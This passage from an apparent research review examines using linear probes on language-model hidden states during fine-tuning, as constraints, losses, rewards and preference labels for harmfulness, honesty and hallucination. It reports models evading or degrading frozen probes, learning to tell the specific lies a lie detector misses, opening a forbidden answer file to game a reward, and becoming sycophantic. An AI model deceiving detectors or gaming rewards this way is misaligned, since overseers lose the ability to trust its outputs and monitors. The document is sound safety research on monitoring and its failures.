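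*RefusalGuard* widens the constraint. It penalises the change in a hidden state along each of several refusal directions:

$$L_{\text{geom}} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \bigl( b_j \cdot (h' - h) \bigr)^2$$

When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 10 harmful examples with its refusal direction held in place, attacks succeeded 0.9% to 2.0% of the time on three benchmarks, compared with 69% to 75% after LoRA fine-tuning. But accuracy on school mathematics problems was lower, at 67% compared with 76% with LoRA.

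This is a large improvement, but it does not show that several directions work better than one. RefusalGuard also replaces LoRA with small learned edits to the hidden states, leaving the original weights frozen, and its main comparison does not include a one-direction version. The penalty was also applied to the harmful training examples, which benign customer data would not contain.

### SafeHold and the angle it did not train on

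SafeHold, the defence by Tian and colleagues, constrains a model's responses to eight harmful requests. Its loss does not include any direction in the hidden states, so measuring such a direction gives better evidence than it would under ProCon.

Tian and colleagues computed a "harmfulness direction" from 48 harmful and 48 harmless requests and measured how far fine-tuning turned it from its position in the original model. Across five models, harmful fine-tuning turned it by an average of 54.4° (a cosine of about 0.58) without a defense and 20.4° (about 0.94) with SafeHold. SafeHold also reduced average attack success from 95.1% to 23.1%.

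They also estimated the probability that an answer to a harmful request would open with one of 22 refusal phrases. It was between 0.52 and 0.92 in the original models, 0.03 to 0.07 after undefended fine-tuning, and 0.34 to 0.77 with SafeHold. This is weaker evidence of safety than the first measure, because both of SafeHold's training terms act on how answers begin. The recovery does show that the effect extends beyond the eight requests used in training, since none of them were among the 48 tested.

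Measuring the angle of the harmfulness direction revealed a change that refitting a probe did not. In three of the undefended models, new probes fitted to the later layers still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.97, although the models complied with at least 97% of harmful requests in one benchmark. In two of those three, both from the Llama family, the harmfulness direction had turned by about 70° from its position in the original model.

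A small angle still does not reliably indicate that a defended model is safe. With SafeHold, the two Llama models ended at 25° and 26°, which means the other three averaged about 17°. Yet attacks succeeded more often on those three, about 30% of the time on average compared with 13% for the Llamas. The models differ in many other ways, so the angle could still be a useful indicator of safety within a single model.

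Tian and colleagues also trained each model with only one of SafeHold's two terms, which left average attack success much higher. If the angle tracks safety, it should be clearly larger in these versions. They report angles only for the undefended models and the full method, but the data for this better test should be easy to obtain.

### Constraining a few output tokens

A provider can also constrain the words that make up a refusal instead of the hidden states. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* with a method called PACT. To find the relevant tokens, they compared a chat model with its base model and looked for tokens that the chat model makes more likely when it responds to harmful requests. The top 50 include "I", "cannot", "but" and "provide".

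Raising the scores of these 50 tokens in the base model cut attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of random tokens had almost no effect. Suppressing them raised attack success only to 41.5%, so the 50 tokens seem sufficient to produce refusals but not strictly necessary. The test used only harmful prompts, so it does not show how often raising the scores would make the model refuse harmless ones.

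During fine-tuning, PACT applies a KL penalty to these 50 tokens at each position of the training answers, with more weight on the tokens that most distinguish the chat model. The rest of the vocabulary is free to adapt to the customer's task. In the results below, 10% of the examples in each training set were harmful and the rest were school mathematics problems. Attack success is measured on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

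| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | PACT | Task accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Task accuracy, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.0% | 94.5% | 29.5% | 81.7% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 87.0% | 0.0% | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 86.0% | 14.5% | 75.7% | 79.8% |

The choice of tokens explains only part of the benefit. In a separate experiment on classifying news articles, a KL penalty on the whole vocabulary left attack success at 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered attack success to 69.0%, and weighting those tokens lowered it to 51.5%. Changing the reference the model has to match produced the largest drop, to 10.5%.

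The reason for that change is also relevant to ProCon. When a training example contains a harmful answer, the original model predicts each next token after reading the harmful text so far. By then it may no longer be inclined to refuse, so keeping the fine-tuned model close to those predictions gives little protection. Wang and colleagues therefore mix in predictions that the original model makes from the answer without the request. ProCon's reference projections likewise come from the original model as it reads the training answers, including harmful ones. This might be one reason its constant penalty lowered LLaMA2's attack success by 32 points with benign data but only 11 with harmful examples added, though neither group tested this explanation.

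Wang and colleagues also show that the scores of the 50 tokens stayed much closer to the original model's with PACT than without it. Like ProCon's steady direction, this mainly confirms that the penalty worked. Measuring the refusal direction would be a more informative check on a PACT-trained model, since PACT's penalty does not act on that direction directly. Wang and colleagues did not measure it, so it is unknown whether this check would distinguish their Qwen model, which still complied with 29.5% of the HarmBench requests, from their Llama model, which complied with none.

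## Using a probe score as a training loss

SBR and ProCon penalise a model for departing from its original hidden states, which helps only if the original model was safe. If the model already complies with harmful requests, a provider can instead train it towards a chosen probe score, for example until a harmfulness probe scores its answers as harmless. The most direct way is to use the score as a training loss and backpropagate through the probe into the model.

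The gradient gives the effect of a small change in each of the model's weights $\theta$. For a linear probe with score $z = w \cdot h + b$, it is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta} = w^{\top} \frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}.$$

The probe's weights $w$ appear in this formula, so the gradient gives the exact direction in which moving the hidden state lowers the score fastest. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a score that falls because the model writes different text and one that falls because the same text produces different hidden states. A gradient through the probe acts on the hidden states, so it can lower an answer's score without changing its text.

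### The training loop

Libon, Panfilov and colleagues studied this kind of training in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. In their harmfulness experiments, they started with two models that comply with most harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusal direction they had removed. They fitted a probe at layer 19 to text from BeaverTails, a dataset whose answers are labelled safe or unsafe. They gave each token the label of its answer.

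Training then ran for 50 steps. At each step the model answered eight harmful and eight benign requests, the probe scored the answer tokens, and training adjusted a LoRA adapter to reduce

$$L = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 + z(h_t)\bigr) + \beta \, \mathrm{KL},$$

where $T$ is the set of scored tokens. The first term is a hinge loss. A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the sum, while a token with a score of −1 or lower adds nothing, so training stops pushing a token once it is on the harmless side by a margin of 1. A loss that never quite stops pushing gave almost the same results.

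The second term is a KL penalty on ordinary benign conversations, with $\beta$ set to 16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama. It protects the model's general abilities but provides no target for its answers to harmful requests.

A single linear probe divides the space of hidden states with one flat boundary. The researchers also tried a detector made of sixteen probes, which flags a token if any one of their scores $v_k$ is positive:

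$$\max_{k} v_k(h) > 0.$$

To count as harmless, a hidden state must lie on the right side of all sixteen boundaries. Both detectors also had non-linear versions.

The experiments also varied whether and how the probe changed during training. A frozen probe kept its original weights. A continuously updated probe resumed training from its latest weights after every step, using the changed model's hidden states. A retrained probe started from scratch after every step.

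### Zero loss, harmful answers

When the probes were frozen, the probe loss fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers. The table shows StrongREJECT scores for 40 harmful requests. StrongREJECT uses a language model to rate how much harmful help an answer gives, from 0 to 1. In the "prefilled" columns, the answer already began with a few compliant words. DPO, the comparison method, trains a model to prefer the harmless answer in each pair of answers. The sixteen-probe detector is the non-linear one.

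| Training | Mistral | Mistral, prefilled | Llama | Llama, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DPO, 5,000 pairs | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| One probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Sixteen probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| One probe, continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Sixteen probes, continuously updated | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
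| One probe, retrained | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Sixteen probes, retrained | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Updating the probe made far more difference than changing the number of probes. Sixteen probes beat one when the researchers updated them continuously, but on Llama they did worse than one when retrained from scratch. On Mistral, varying the number from 1 to 64 barely changed the trade-off between safety and ability. Fel and colleagues reran the single-probe experiment on both models with a different set of requests and got much the same result. Training against a fixed probe left the harmful score at 0.53 to 0.62, while refitting the probe brought it down to 0.05 to 0.07 by the fiftieth update.

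The prefilled answers are a demanding test because they raised the score of the standard, safety-trained Llama 3 8B from 0.09 to 0.59. Models trained with continuously updated probes scored at most 0.14 on this test. They also scored at most 0.13 under an automated jailbreak attack, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the attack lowered the score of Mistral without probe training from 0.73 to 0.52.

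For each run, Libon and colleagues used the training step with the lowest harmful score on a separate set of requests, considering only steps that kept at least 95% of the original model's average on three ability tests. A model could meet this threshold and still do worse on one of the tests. The Llama trained against sixteen updated probes improved from 0.50 to 0.56 on school mathematics but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on following instructions.

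The comparison with DPO in the table isn't quite fair, because the probes used data that didn't have to be paired. In a separate test on Mistral, every method received the same pairs. Probe training gave a better trade-off than DPO with 500 to 1,000 pairs and a similar one with 5,000, so its main advantage may be that it needs less data.

### How the frozen probe fails

Suppose training moves every hidden state by the same distance $s$ against the probe's direction. With $\hat w$ for that direction scaled to length 1, the new score is

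$$z(h - s\hat w) = z(h) - s \lVert w \rVert.$$

Every score falls by the same amount, as in the earlier example in which moving the threshold repaired the monitor completely.

Libon and colleagues observed almost this result. The frozen probe's average scores for harmful and harmless answers both fell, until the average for harmful answers was on the harmless side of the fixed boundary. The two groups stayed separable, and a new linear probe fitted after training reached an AUROC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before. Moving the threshold might therefore seem enough here too.

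The rerun by Fel and colleagues suggests that the original model's probe was degraded as well as evaded. After training, its AUROC on 1,000 fixed answers had fallen from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether the training probe was fixed or refitted. A uniform shift in scores could not have caused this drop, because it leaves AUROC unchanged. A new linear probe on the same models recovered an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86.

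The hinge loss may explain this. It pushes down a harmful token's score of 2 but leaves alone a harmless token already at −1, so it tends to close the gap between the two groups along the probe's direction. The two groups move together only to the extent that they share weights. In a longer run on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30 after 400 updates, so it usually ranked harmful answers below harmless ones. New linear probes still had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.87.

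Moving the old monitor to another layer would not have helped much. The training loss used layer 19, but probes from the original model lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, because the gradient also changes the layers below the one the probe reads.

Probes normally lose some accuracy after any training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a fall from 0.864 to 0.714 for a frozen probe, and to 0.792 for a refit one, in a model trained by reinforcement learning to write code with no probe in the loss. In the harmfulness experiments, however, the original probe kept its AUROC of 0.87 when training included no harm penalty. Fel and colleagues then took a method that scored the model's text with a separate frozen copy of the model, and changed it only by adding the hinge loss on the model's own hidden states. The original probe's AUROC dropped by 0.15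 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74.

### Why updating the probe works

Updating the probe after each step moves its boundary back between the activations for harmful and harmless text, so shifting activations across the old boundary lowers the loss only temporarily. Training can keep the loss low only by making the two kinds of text indistinguishable to every new probe or by making the model write less harmful text. In these experiments, it mostly did the latter.

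The updated and retrained probes turned by up to about 90° from their starting direction, and at 90° the new direction has no component along the old one. A hidden state can contain many directions that separate harmful from harmless cases. Youstra and colleagues found 100 at right angles to each other. Refitting a probe may therefore give a different one after a modest change in the model, so a large turn doesn't necessarily mean that the model rebuilt its whole representation of harm.

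Changes in the average hidden states give a more cautious estimate. The difference between the averages for harmful and harmless answers rotated by up to 62° on Mistral and 58° on Llama when the gradient passed through the probe. But it also rotated by about 50° in a Mistral run without such a gradient, and the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84 in that run. A provider therefore cannot tell from the angle alone whether its old probe still works, and has to test it on labelled answers.

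Before these experiments, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had worried that updating the probe would be more dangerous than keeping it frozen. He argued in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that a new probe could probably read a model trained against a frozen probe, whereas regularly retraining the probe might produce representations that no probe could easily read. One commenter replied that a model that had escaped earlier probes by moving the information linearly would probably keep doing so.

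The results so far support the commenter's view. New linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 after training with continuously updated probes and 0.84 to 0.90 after training with retrained ones, although some later layers became harder to probe in the retrained runs. In the rerun, a non-linear probe improved on a linear one by only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in a model trained without a harm penalty. There was no sign that the information had moved into a form that only a non-linear probe could read.

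A toy experiment by Fel and colleagues shows how Nanda's worry could still come true. They trained a small network to use a feature, then repeatedly removed the direction that encoded it during further training. When they did this every 20 steps or less often, the network encoded the feature along a new direction that a linear probe could read. When they did it every 10 steps or more often, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the feature's variation, but a non-linear probe explained 99%, and the network still relied on the feature. Removing a direction is a harsher intervention than a probe loss, and this was a single run of a tiny model, but the result gives a provider a reason to fit a non-linear probe too when it checks a model trained on a probe loss.

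The success of the refit probes also shows less than "monitorability" suggests. In the main test, the trained model read answers from BeaverTails rather than writing its own, so the result shows only that the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text when reading it. A monitor in use has to recognise harm in what the model writes after training, which may look quite different.

### Recipes instead of refusals

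The models' responses were often strange. At the chosen steps of the continuously updated runs, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful requests. One Llama model answered a request about a bomb with a dessert recipe. Another response was presented as a program for hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency, but its code called functions that do not exist. Asked for a strategy for posting fake customer reviews, a model counted from 1 to 61. Broken text like this made up a large share of the responses, particularly on Mistral.

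The choice of starting models explains part of this. Removing Llama's refusal direction had made refusing difficult, so the model had to learn some other way to avoid harmful text. The loss also did not favour refusals. It treated a polite refusal, a recipe and a list of numbers the same if the probe scored them all as harmless, and the KL penalty encouraged sensible text only on benign conversations.

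When the probes were updated during training, a separate judge reading the answers found that most of the harmful instructions were gone, so the model had not merely learned to lower the probe's score without removing the harm. With frozen probes, the harmful instructions remained. The protection from updated probes also held when refusal directions were removed. That intervention raised the standard Llama's harmful score from 0.09 to 0.76 but changed the scores of models trained with continuously updated probes by no more than 0.07, because those models never relied on refusing.

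But a model that answers a request for bomb instructions with a dessert recipe has not clearly learned why it should withhold the instructions, and a user cannot tell from the answer that the model is declining. When Libon and colleagues fitted a new probe to the Llama model that wrote the recipe, the probe scored the word "bomb" highest, so the topic still registered as harmful even though the answer was not. The training is best described as suppressing harmful output, with some damage to the quality of the answers.

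That damage may extend to harmless requests. Libon and colleagues found that their models refused at most 6% of 250 safe requests that look harmful, but counting refusals is a poor test for models that hardly ever refuse. Fel and colleagues counted answers instead. By the fiftieth update, the models with harmful scores of 0.05 to 0.07 answered only 36% to 52% of such requests. When the researchers chose earlier or gentler versions that answered at least 80% and kept 95% of the original ability, the harmful score was 0.16 on Mistral and 0.19 on Llama. No strength of the probe loss they tried brought the harmful score below 0.15 under those conditions.

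### Honesty under pressure

The honesty experiments produced more natural answers. Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before answering, against deception probes at 16 layers. They tested it on 100 questions from MASK, a benchmark in which a model states its belief in a neutral setting and is then pressured to say something else. The honesty score is the share of questions on which the model doesn't contradict its stated belief.

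| Detector, continuously updated | MASK honesty |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.47 |
| One linear probe | 0.63 |
| Sixteen probes, non-linear | 0.70 |
| Sixteen probes, linear | 0.75 |

When asked for a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model produced one with made-up whistleblowers and a made-up secret congressional hearing. The model trained against sixteen non-linear probes answered that the fossil evidence was overwhelming. The researchers did not see the broken text or changes of subject that had appeared in the harmfulness runs.

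The size of the improvement is uncertain. With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, too large to rank the three detectors with confidence. For each run, the researchers also picked the training step with the highest MASK score among those that preserved general ability. Choosing the best of up to 30 noisy measurements makes a result look better than it would on new questions.

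New deception probes reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on examples like those used in training, but only 0.69 to 0.72 on MASK. The original model's figure on MASK was already low, at 0.73. The probe was therefore a mediocre detector of dishonesty on MASK, even though training against it helped there, and a provider could not have relied on it to find the remaining dishonest answers.

### Further training and harmful data

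Probe training did not protect a model against later fine-tuning. Libon and colleagues fine-tuned four of their probe-trained Llama models on 400 benign conversations. The harmful score of the model trained against sixteen updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard Llama 3 8B stayed at about 0.12. Probe training may have given a harmful model only a small correction that later training easily overrode, though the researchers did not test this. When at least 20% of the conversations were harmful, every model, including the standard one, ended with a harmful score between 0.66 and 0.87.

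A provider therefore cannot apply a probe loss once and then let customers fine-tune the model on their own data. It would have to keep the loss in place during each customer's job, which was not tested in the published experiments. Those experiments lasted 50 steps or fewer on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In longer runs by Fel and colleagues, training through the probe eventually reduced the answers to fragments. It also made the hidden-state vectors longer, in some cases past a cut-off beyond which the training code left those tokens out of the penalty, so part of the fall in the loss could come from their exclusion.

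The experiments also lacked a capable adversary. Libon and colleagues did not design their jailbreak attacks to target the probe, and they note that earlier attacks tailored to similar defences have succeeded. The training also did not reward harmful answers, so the models lost little by giving up those answers to lower the probe loss. Training on a customer's dataset that contains harmful examples would reward them. Nanda points out in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that training tends to take the easiest route, and that an intervention has to be much more robust when breaking it is the only way to do well on the task.

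## Using a probe score as a reward or a preference label

A probe can also influence training without any gradient passing through it. The model writes complete answers, the probe scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The score can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, or it can determine which of two answers the model is trained to prefer. This training can still favour harmful answers that the probe scores as harmless, even though it does not directly push hidden states across the probe's boundary.

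### Two ways to lower a score

Suppose a model with weights $\theta$ writes the answer $y$ to a request $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and a probe on that model's hidden states gives the answer a score $s_\theta(y)$, where lower is better. The average score is

$$S(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, s_\theta(y).$$

Both factors depend on the weights, so the gradient has two parts. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, each part is an average over the answers that the model writes:

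$$\nabla S = \mathbb{E}\bigl[ s_\theta(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[ \nabla s_\theta(y) \bigr].$$

Fel and colleagues distinguish these two ways to lower a score. The first term changes how often the model writes each answer, and the second changes the hidden states behind a given text. The probe losses in the previous section include the second term. Standard reinforcement learning omits it and treats each score as a fixed number, so no gradient passes through the probe. The score only determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each sampled answer.

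GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, samples several answers to the same request and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose a probe gives four answers harmfulness scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward is the negative of the score. The average reward is −0.5, so the answers get weights of −0.4, −0.2, +0.2 and +0.4, and training makes the last two more likely. If the answer that scored 0.3 is harmful but the probe misses this because of its wording, training makes a harmful answer more likely. Over many training steps, such errors can teach the model to give harmful answers of this kind regularly.

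In preference training, the probe has even less influence. DPO minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)} \right),$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the reference. The probe decides which answer is $y^+$ and which is $y^-$, and its score appears nowhere in the formula.

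Using a probe score as a reward or a preference label still changes the hidden states, because the same weights produce both the hidden states and the answers. But it can damage the probe much less than using the score as a loss. Fel and colleagues' harmfulness probe lost most of its accuracy when used as a loss, but kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86 when used as a reward, close to the original 0.87.

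They found the same difference in a test of cheating. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target, which was also in a file it had been told not to open. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted an internal score for forbidden actions from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly, whether or not a gradient passed through the score. But with the gradient, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, close to guessing, while in the other versions it stayed at 87% to 90%. A refit probe reached 97% to 98% in every case.

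The improvement also carried over to a task that wasn't used in training. In chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file, the original model opened the file in 30% of episodes. Ordinary GRPO on the number puzzles raised this to 99%, while every model trained with an internal score opened the file in at most 0.4% of episodes.

### Choosing preference pairs with a probe

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compared preference training with a probe loss on Gemma-3-1B, a small model that had not been through safety training. The model responded to toxic comments from online discussions. Each probe was a linear classifier that took the hidden states at one layer, averaged over the answer. It was trained on 500 answers that an existing text classifier had labelled toxic or non-toxic.

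For the preference experiment, the model wrote five answers to each of 10,000 comments. The answer with the lowest toxicity score was labeled preferred, and the answer with the highest was labeled rejected. The scores came from one probe, the average of ten probes, or, for comparison, the text classifier.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained the model to predict the toxic comments themselves, as a developer might by using unfiltered social media data. They added a frozen probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss and passed gradients through the probe. In the ten-probe version, the probes took turns supplying this estimate. The table gives the share of toxic answers after training and the AUROC of three groups of probes. The held-out probes learned from separate data and were not used to train the model.

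| Training | Toxic answers | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refit probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs chosen by text classifier | 11% | None used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference pairs chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference pairs chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no probe loss | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
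| Toxic comments, loss from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic comments, loss from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic answers 22% to 23% of the time, so all three kinds of preference training reduced toxicity. Surprisingly, probes remained more accurate when probes had chosen the pairs than when the text classifier had. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model has to keep the features a probe reads in order to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment tested it, and the text classifier's pairs also required the model to tell toxic answers from harmless ones.

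Chance could account for much of the difference. Wehner and Fritz ran each version once and warn that the results are noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 comments, so a figure of 11% has a standard error of about 3 points. If the AUROCs also came from about 100 answers, only about 11 of the classifier-trained model's answers would be toxic, and its AUROC of 0.866 would have a standard error of about 0.07, as large as its gap from the one-probe result. The experiment supports only the conclusion that choosing pairs with a probe did not noticeably damage the probe.

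As expected, training with the probe loss slightly lowered the training probe's AUROC, from 0.974 to 0.942, and refitting the probe restored it to 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think the scores mostly fell together, so a lower threshold would recover much of the accuracy. The loss did little to reduce toxicity, however. The drop from 38% to 35% is within the noise, and raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 1,000 brought no steady improvement.

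Toxicity is also an easy target because it is visible in the text. The researchers could not tell whether preference training had removed the model's toxic tendencies or only its toxic wording. They chose toxicity as a proof of concept and expect probes to be most useful for behaviour that text does not reveal, such as deception.

A probe can also help only if individual answers differ in the property it detects. Fel and colleagues studied preference data that made a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model more sycophantic, meaning it gave up its answers more readily when a user objected. A language model judged less than 1% of the training answers sycophantic. Removing 30,000 pairs that a sycophancy probe had selected reduced the model's sycophancy only slightly. Using an internal score to adjust the reward did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduced sycophancy only by making the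 model learn less overall.

### Rewarding corrections of false claims

The most developed use of probes as rewards concerns hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Checking such claims takes a lot of work because a person or another model has to look each one up. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes to imitate those checks. They first had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, search the web to label claims in long answers by Gemma-3-12B. They then used these labels to train one probe to find factual claims and another to predict whether those claims were false.

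When the second probe flags a claim, the system asks the model in a separate conversation whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, grade the result. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by two ratings from the original model, of whether the text is readable and whether it is on topic. A reply that gets a high probe score but makes no sense therefore earns little reward. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 to have Gemini check every reply.

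With the probing system running, the trained model produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model's own answers and 13 from retractions and corrections that fixed individual claims. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made later errors less likely. This last effect depends only partly on training. According to *Features as Rewards*, a post by Goodfire, the company behind the work, the original model reduced hallucinations by 24.9% this way when it ran with the same system. A provider that trained with these probes and then switched them off would probably see a reduction nearer 10% than 58%.

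The trained model's answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so the improvement did not come from saying less. Its results on standard benchmarks were also similar. Gemini both supplied the probes' labels and graded the final answers, so any systematic error in its judgements could have affected both, although the researchers audited its labels by hand.

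Prasad and colleagues then tested whether the reward probes still worked after training. The trained model wrote 32 replies to each flagged claim, and the probes picked the best one. The share of claims corrected or retracted was almost the same whether the probes read the trained model's hidden states or the original's. This is good evidence that the probes could still rank replies after training, though it comes from a single training run. At a fixed threshold, 85% to 88% of the alarms from the probes that detect false claims were correct on the trained model, and these probes caught 56% to 61% of its hallucinations. They were therefore useful, but the hallucinations they missed limit how much any correction system built on them can achieve.

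### What a frozen copy prevents

During training, Prasad and colleagues computed every reward on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy read the text that the trained model had written, and the probe read the copy's hidden states. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, the score is $s_{\theta_0}(y)$, which does not depend on the weights in training, so

$$\nabla_\theta\, s_{\theta_0}(y) = 0.$$

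Ordinary reinforcement learning already omits this term, but scoring with a frozen copy of the model gives further protection. When the score comes from the model in training, an incidental change in its hidden states can alter later rewards, and training may then reinforce that change. A frozen copy always gives the same text the same score, so the model can earn a better score only by writing something different.

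The frozen copy and the probe together act as a text classifier, and as with other text classifiers, training can find wording that the probe misclassifies. In Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiments, training with a frozen copy reduced the average harmful score from about 0.7 to 0.01 on both models. However, the models also refused 14% to 20% of safe requests, compared with 2% to 10% after training with a probe loss. With longer training, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the probe still scored as harmless.

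Using a frozen copy also gives up one of the main advantages of a probe, which is access to the trained model's own representations. The trained model may represent an answer as deceptive because of something it learned during fine-tuning, while the copy receives only plausible text. The problem would be worse with encoded answers, because the copy cannot decode an encoding that only the trained model has learned. He and colleagues found that probes on a model that cannot decode the answers do little better than chance, so a reward computed from the copy would do little to discourage harmful encoded answers.

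### Lies that a detector misses

Cundy and Gleave (2025) show in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* how far a model can exploit such misreadings. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an AI-powered app whether anything unusual has happened recently, and the deceptive answer conceals that the app recommended unsuitable content to children.

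The lie detector, a linear probe on the original model's hidden states, was trained on 5% of the data and helped label the rest. A truthful answer scored 1, a lie the detector caught scored −1, and a lie it missed scored 2. The score of 2 represents human raters who prefer a pleasing lie when nobody warns them about it. Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on the resulting preferences, or with GRPO and a reward model trained to predict them.

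If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, the average lie is worth

$$2(1 - t) - t = 2 - 3t,$$

which is more than the 1 point for the truth only if $t$ is below one third. A model that lied without regard to the detector should therefore do worse than an honest one even with a mediocre detector. Yet after GRPO with a detector that caught 57% of lies, 93% of the model's answers were lies. The average lie was worth only 0.29 points, so the model must have learned to tell the particular lies that the detector missed. With a detector that caught 95%, only 8% of answers were lies.

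DPO produced far fewer lies. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, 15% of the answers were lies, and the rate stayed below 25% for detectors of realistic quality. This is probably because DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers, while GRPO lets the model try its own answers and learn which succeed. This difference may also help explain why the probes kept working in Wehner and Fritz's preference experiment, where the original model had written all the answers before training began.

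No gradient passed through the detector in these experiments. Cundy and Gleave also measured evasion on the original model's hidden states, so the GRPO models had evaded the detector through their wording alone. Running the detector on a frozen copy of the original model would not have prevented this. However, many of the lies scored just below the threshold and still well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms.

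A probe that is accurate on existing answers isn't necessarily a safe reward either. In a student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) fitted a probe that predicted with an AUROC of 0.98 whether a small model had solved an arithmetic puzzle. Using the probe to choose the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. But training the model with the probe's score as the reward lowered accuracy by 25 points, because the model picked up stylistic habits that had merely accompanied correct answers. Multiplying the score by an exact checker's verdict prevented this drop. Arithmetic answers can be checked exactly, but providers usually turn to probes for tasks where no exact checker exists.

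### When honesty earns the reward

These results become easier to compare if one asks what honest and dishonest answers earn. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and then earns $r$. A dishonest answer earns $b$, but a detector catches it with probability $t$ and subtracts a penalty $\lambda$. Honesty earns more on average when

$$pr > b - \lambda t.$$

A better detector or a larger penalty makes this condition easier to satisfy. But training can find dishonest answers that the detector misses, and $t$ is close to zero for those answers. The condition then becomes $pr > b$, which doesn't depend on the penalty.

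*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested this second condition in settings without a detector. In one, a model had to say whether a program was correct. Calling it correct always earned $b$, because the reward did not check that claim, while calling it buggy earned $r$ only if the model gave an input that exposed the bug. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that started with $pr$ above $b$ ended with the model mostly bluffing. Some runs that started with $pr$ slightly below $b$ also stayed honest, because the models became better at finding bugs during training. Rewarding honesty too much caused a different error. When $pr$ was three times $b$, two models called about half of all correct programs buggy.

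In Fel and colleagues' number puzzles, the target always followed a simple rule, so a model could earn the full reward without opening the forbidden file. The model that hallucinated could also stay honest by retracting claims it was unable to correct. Both trained models improved, and the probes remained useful. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, an undetected lie earned twice the reward of the truth, so honesty depended on the detector and on how freely the model could search. A customer's harmful training examples would create a similar conflict, because a model could imitate them well only by giving harmful answers.

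The share of lies a detector catches depends partly on how many false alarms the provider accepts. Cundy and Gleave's detector caught about 91% of lies when it flagged 1% of truthful answers, but only about 68% when it flagged 0.1%. The stricter limit means fewer false alarms for people to review. But in their GRPO experiments, training with detectors that caught fewer than about 70% of lies usually produced deceptive models. They recommend a catch rate above 90% on data similar to the training data.

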